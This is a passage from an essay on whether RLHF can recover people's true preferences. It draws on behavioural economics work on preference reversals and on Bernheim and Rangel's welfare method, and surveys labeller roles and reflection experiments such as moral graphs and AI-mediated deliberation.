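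Economists who correct such choices usually appeal to what the person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues test this idea with an imaginary cafeteria customer, Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has all those powers but otherwise feels as Joe does. SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is worth more to him. If they don't, and he feels drawn to whichever is at the front, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it.

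If that is right, removing every error from Joe's reasoning may not reveal a stable preference between cake and fruit. Infante and colleagues conclude that the usual approach assumes each person has an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, which the person's psychology distorts. They know of no psychological evidence for such an agent.

Experiments on gambling support their doubts. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), describes a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where players compared bets like these two:

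- a safe bet, with an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
- a long shot, with a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5

The safe bet and the long shot are each worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, players priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% did so.

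Two economists designed an experiment to discredit this result, but the reversals persisted even after they addressed 13 possible objections. A later study attributed 90% of the reversals to the method of asking and 10% to circular preferences. The method probably matters because people pay more attention to the size of a prize when they have to answer in money. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference when asked for it.

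Developers who collect both ratings and choices could face the same problem. If rating an answer out of 100 draws more attention to its length than choosing between two answers does, the two methods will produce different utilities, even with careful labellers. More data from either method wouldn't show which utilities are right.

The casino result doesn't show that all preferences are this fragile, though, because the two bets were equally good on average and players had little reason to favour either. In the kidney studies, people mostly repeated their own answers, even on the controversial pairs. Economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But people may simply learn to be consistent to avoid the penalties, without revealing which of their original answers was right.

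Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shift while they make a decision, and that these shifts faded within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They take this as evidence that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. It also suggests that people return to more stable preferences afterwards. If so, a choice between two chatbot answers may partly reflect a temporary preference.

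Reflection can remove an inconsistency without revealing a preference that already existed. Infante and colleagues discuss the statistician Leonard Savage, who had to choose between gambles in two situations.

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000 |
| Situation 2 | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2.5 million |

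Savage preferred the first option in situation 1 and the second in situation 2, which contradicted his own theory of rational choice. He then pictured the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets and noticed that only 11 tickets made any difference to either choice. He decided he would want the $500,000 if one of those 11 came up, so he reversed his choice in situation 2. Reversing his choice in situation 1 instead would have made him just as consistent. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with what he did, but no reason to think it led to the only correct answer. If they are right, a person's considered values may depend on where their reflection starts.

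Not everyone accepts this criticism. *The Econ within or the Econ above*, a later defence of correcting preferences, relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how the person reasons. The defence therefore doesn't have to assume a hidden agent who reasons perfectly. But Savage's case is still a problem, because his attitudes could have been made to fit together in more than one way. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) also acknowledge in *‘On the Econ within’*, their reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they had attributed to him.

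Infante and colleagues offer a more modest alternative, which they call regularisation. An economist can adjust inconsistent choices to fit a useful model, as long as nobody claims that the person had those consistent preferences all along. RLHF can be defended in the same way. A reward model has to give every answer a number, and a consistent summary of inconsistent judgements may still train a useful chatbot. But on this view, better estimates of β improve the summary without showing whether people would endorse it.

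### Discarding choices made under poor conditions

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a method that doesn't depend on underlying preferences. It counts x as better than y for a person if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses y because of the time of day or how someone presents the options, the method gives no ranking.

To get more rankings, they discard choices in which the person misunderstood the options, for example because the person overlooked something, misremembered a fact or wrongly predicted the consequences. Evidence of the misunderstanding must come from something other than the choices, such as a test of what the person knew. They define a mistake as a choice that the person made while misunderstanding the options and that conflicts with what the person chooses when they understand them better. American visitors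 to Britain make this kind of mistake when they look left before stepping into the road, though the traffic comes from the right. They want to cross safely, and they choose differently when they notice the traffic.

The method handles some labelling problems better than a Boltzmann fit does.

| What the labeller does | Boltzmann fit | After discarding suspect choices |
|---|---|---|
| Picks "tilt the head back" 95 times in 100, from a false belief | Prefers tilting back | Prefers leaning forward, if she judges again with the facts |
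| Picks a fluent falsehood in nine hurried judgements and the accurate answer in one careful judgement | Prefers the falsehood | Prefers the accurate answer |
| Chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other | Depends on the question | No ranking |

The last row is a problem for RLHF because a reward model can't leave answers unranked. The developer would have to make some further assumption to rank them.

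Random error is another difficulty because, taken literally, the rule removes a ranking after a single slip. Someone who picks the better option 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of doing so 100 times in a row. Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with following the person's usual choice and ignoring the exceptions, which is close to what a Boltzmann fit does. There is no single right way to count how often a person chooses something, since an experimenter can add as many variations of one situation as they like. The person may also choose best in a rare situation, like the single careful judgement in the second row.

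A developer could combine the two approaches by discarding judgements made under poor conditions and fitting a Boltzmann model to the rest. Lowering β where an AI judge suspects a bias is a softer version of this. The result depends on how well the developer can identify poor conditions. Haste and ignorance of a relevant fact are fairly easy to test for, but it is much harder to tell whether someone who enjoys a flattering answer has misunderstood anything.

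We might let users decide by asking them a month later whether they still endorse the rating they gave. This doesn't automatically settle the matter because, as Bernheim and Rangel explain, a choice about which of one's choices should count is just another choice, and people make it under particular conditions too. A month later, users have more distance and know what happened. But someone who was lonely when they gave the rating might reasonably say that they understood the value of comfort better then. To prefer the later judgement, we need a reason to trust it more, such as new information about the answer's effects.

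Correcting labellers' preferences invites the charge of paternalism. Infante and colleagues point out that when a parent limits a small child's chocolate, the child's wish for it isn't a mistake, because the chocolate really is pleasant. Calling a choice a mistake makes people more comfortable overruling it. A developer who gives less weight to labellers' preference for reassuring answers may be correcting an error, or may simply think that people ought to want less reassurance. Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy gives some protection, since it requires the correction to appeal to something the person wants, but a developer who guesses at those deeper wants can still be wrong about them. Giving labellers the missing information and asking them again is safer, because they then make the correction themselves.

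### Judging an answer as an assistant's answer

All these proposals start from what a person wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that preferences are the wrong target. It rejects the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values and that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible. It proposes that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

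*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises their view that labellers comparing answers make "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, about whether an answer is good by the criteria for that kind of answer in that context. A judge at a dog show can recognise a fine poodle without wanting to own one. Similarly, a labeller who likes jokes may still choose a sober answer to a question about cancer, because that is how a good assistant would reply.

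If labellers do judge this way, the shared-utility assumption becomes more plausible, since people with different tastes can apply the same standard, and it becomes clearer what counts as a mistake. But someone has to write the standard, and labellers need to know it. Estimating βs can help to find people who apply an agreed standard badly, but not to judge whether the standard is good. Standards also change. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* points out, comparisons capture what people thought when the developer collected them, and don't update after the model's release.

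### What labellers are there to do

Whether a developer should give some labellers more weight than others depends on why the developer is asking them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Labellers can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can provide evidence about a fact or about a community's views. Or they can have the authority to make decisions that bind the developer, because of whom they represent.

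| Role | What counts as an error | Whether to weight labellers by reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Departing from what the designers would say | Yes |
| Giving evidence about a fact | Getting the fact wrong | Yes, if errors are mostly independent |
| Giving evidence about a community's views | Misreporting those views | Not by how far labellers agree |
| Holding authority | Disagreeing is not an error | No, because dissent counts as a vote |

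OpenAI's InstructGPT is a clear example of the first role. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with themselves as a soft cutoff when choosing labellers. Estimating reliability makes sense for this purpose. The designers can also answer some questions themselves to settle whether a labeller with a negative β is wrong or merely outnumbered. But the resulting utilities are estimates of what the designers value, and the public might not endorse them.

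The method also suits evidence about a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, because the developer should give more weight to labellers who are usually correct. It does not suit evidence about a community's views. If 40% of people find a word offensive, the right estimate is 40%, but a method that discounts the minority as unreliable would push the estimate towards zero. Coyne therefore advises against judging the quality of such labels by how well labellers agree, and recommends giving the reward model the percentage rather than the majority's verdict.

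The conflict is sharpest when labellers hold authority. If a developer convenes a representative panel to decide whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy, members who are repeatedly outvoted would get a low or negative β, so the method would take away their votes because of how they had voted. The developer could still exclude people who click without reading, as long as the test doesn't depend on which answer they pick. Checking whether people repeat their own choices comes closer to meeting that condition than checking whether they agree with others.

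This objection has limited force against most current RLHF. Coyne argues that a lone labeller has no authority, and that a group has it only if the group is random or representative and the developer agrees to be bound by its judgments. Crowd workers whom a company hires to apply its own guidelines meet neither condition. The objection does apply to a company that claims its labellers represent the public and then removes the ones who disagree.

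Many labellers may not know which role they have. Coyne notes that OpenAI asked InstructGPT's labellers to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but did not make clear whether to follow company policy, their own sense of those words or the community's. This ambiguity can make careful people disagree, as can different readings of the word "helpful".

Coyne recommends splitting the work by type of question. Designers would mostly decide matters of style, people with relevant knowledge would judge facts, a sample of the community would report what it finds offensive, and a representative body would settle political controversies. Estimated βs would matter in only some of these processes. The developer would still have to decide how much each score counts when, say, the most accurate answer is also offensive. Coyne acknowledges this and suggests asking who should settle such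 conflicts. Leaving them to the designers makes it clear who is responsible, but it gives a few people power over everyone else's model, which again invites the charge of paternalism.

### Experiments that ask people to reflect

A few researchers have tried to collect something closer to considered values. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each person picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework.

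A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what the reply should take into account. If someone answered with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to, in order to move from political positions to more concrete concerns. One person wanted to encourage the girl to make her own choice without pressing an agenda on her, and another wanted to help her find people with more life experience. For 97% of participants, the chatbot produced a "values card" summarising such concerns, which they could edit.

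In the second stage, participants read three short stories about a fictional person who moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that type of situation. For example, participants judged it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of viewpoints. The result, which the researchers called a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants took a median of 15 minutes to complete the process.

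The graph treats minority views differently from joint estimation. Klingefjord and colleagues tracked a value called "informed autonomy", which came from a woman with relevant experience, having considered an abortion. It rose to the top when they ranked values with PageRank, an algorithm that gives more weight to arrows from highly ranked values. It ranked slightly lower when they counted only direct votes. An unusual view can therefore gain influence if others come to see it as wiser, whereas joint estimation would reduce its weight for being unusual. But this is one value in one scenario, and its rank depended on the ranking method.

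Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out on top. People whose first answers had sounded ideological were just as likely as the others to say their final values expressed what they cared about. This is some evidence that people endorse the values they state after a short period of reflection, and that their first answers can be a poor guide to those values.

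It is weaker evidence that participants had become wiser. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants may have been responding partly to good storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to the model's biases. People can also feel well represented by a skilful summary of something they hadn't thought before the interview, as we would expect if they construct preferences when asked. And 15 minutes may be too short for anyone to discover that they disagree with their new view. The researchers left the training of a model on the graph for later work, so the study doesn't show whether people would prefer that model's answers.

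Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had people reflect in groups on questions such as immigration and the minimum wage. More than 5,000 people in the UK took part across the experiments. Participants first wrote down their opinions. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. Participants criticised the leading draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

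Participants also reported their positions before and after the discussion. Members of a group moved closer together after the mediated process, but not after only exchanging opinions. This shift is hard to interpret, because people may move towards a group's position when they hear a good argument, but also when they learn that most others hold it. The system also looked for statements that a group could agree on, but a person's considered values may well differ from the group's.

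Neither experiment compares people's quick choices between two chatbot answers with the same people's choices after reflection. Klingefjord and colleagues asked about values without collecting such choices first, and Tessler and colleagues measured positions on political questions. Among the studies of labellers, the study of repeated ChatGPT judgements had people choose twice, but nobody gave them new information or asked them to think harder the second time. The labellers in *VariErr NLI* reconsidered their own work, but on a task in which people's values hardly matter.
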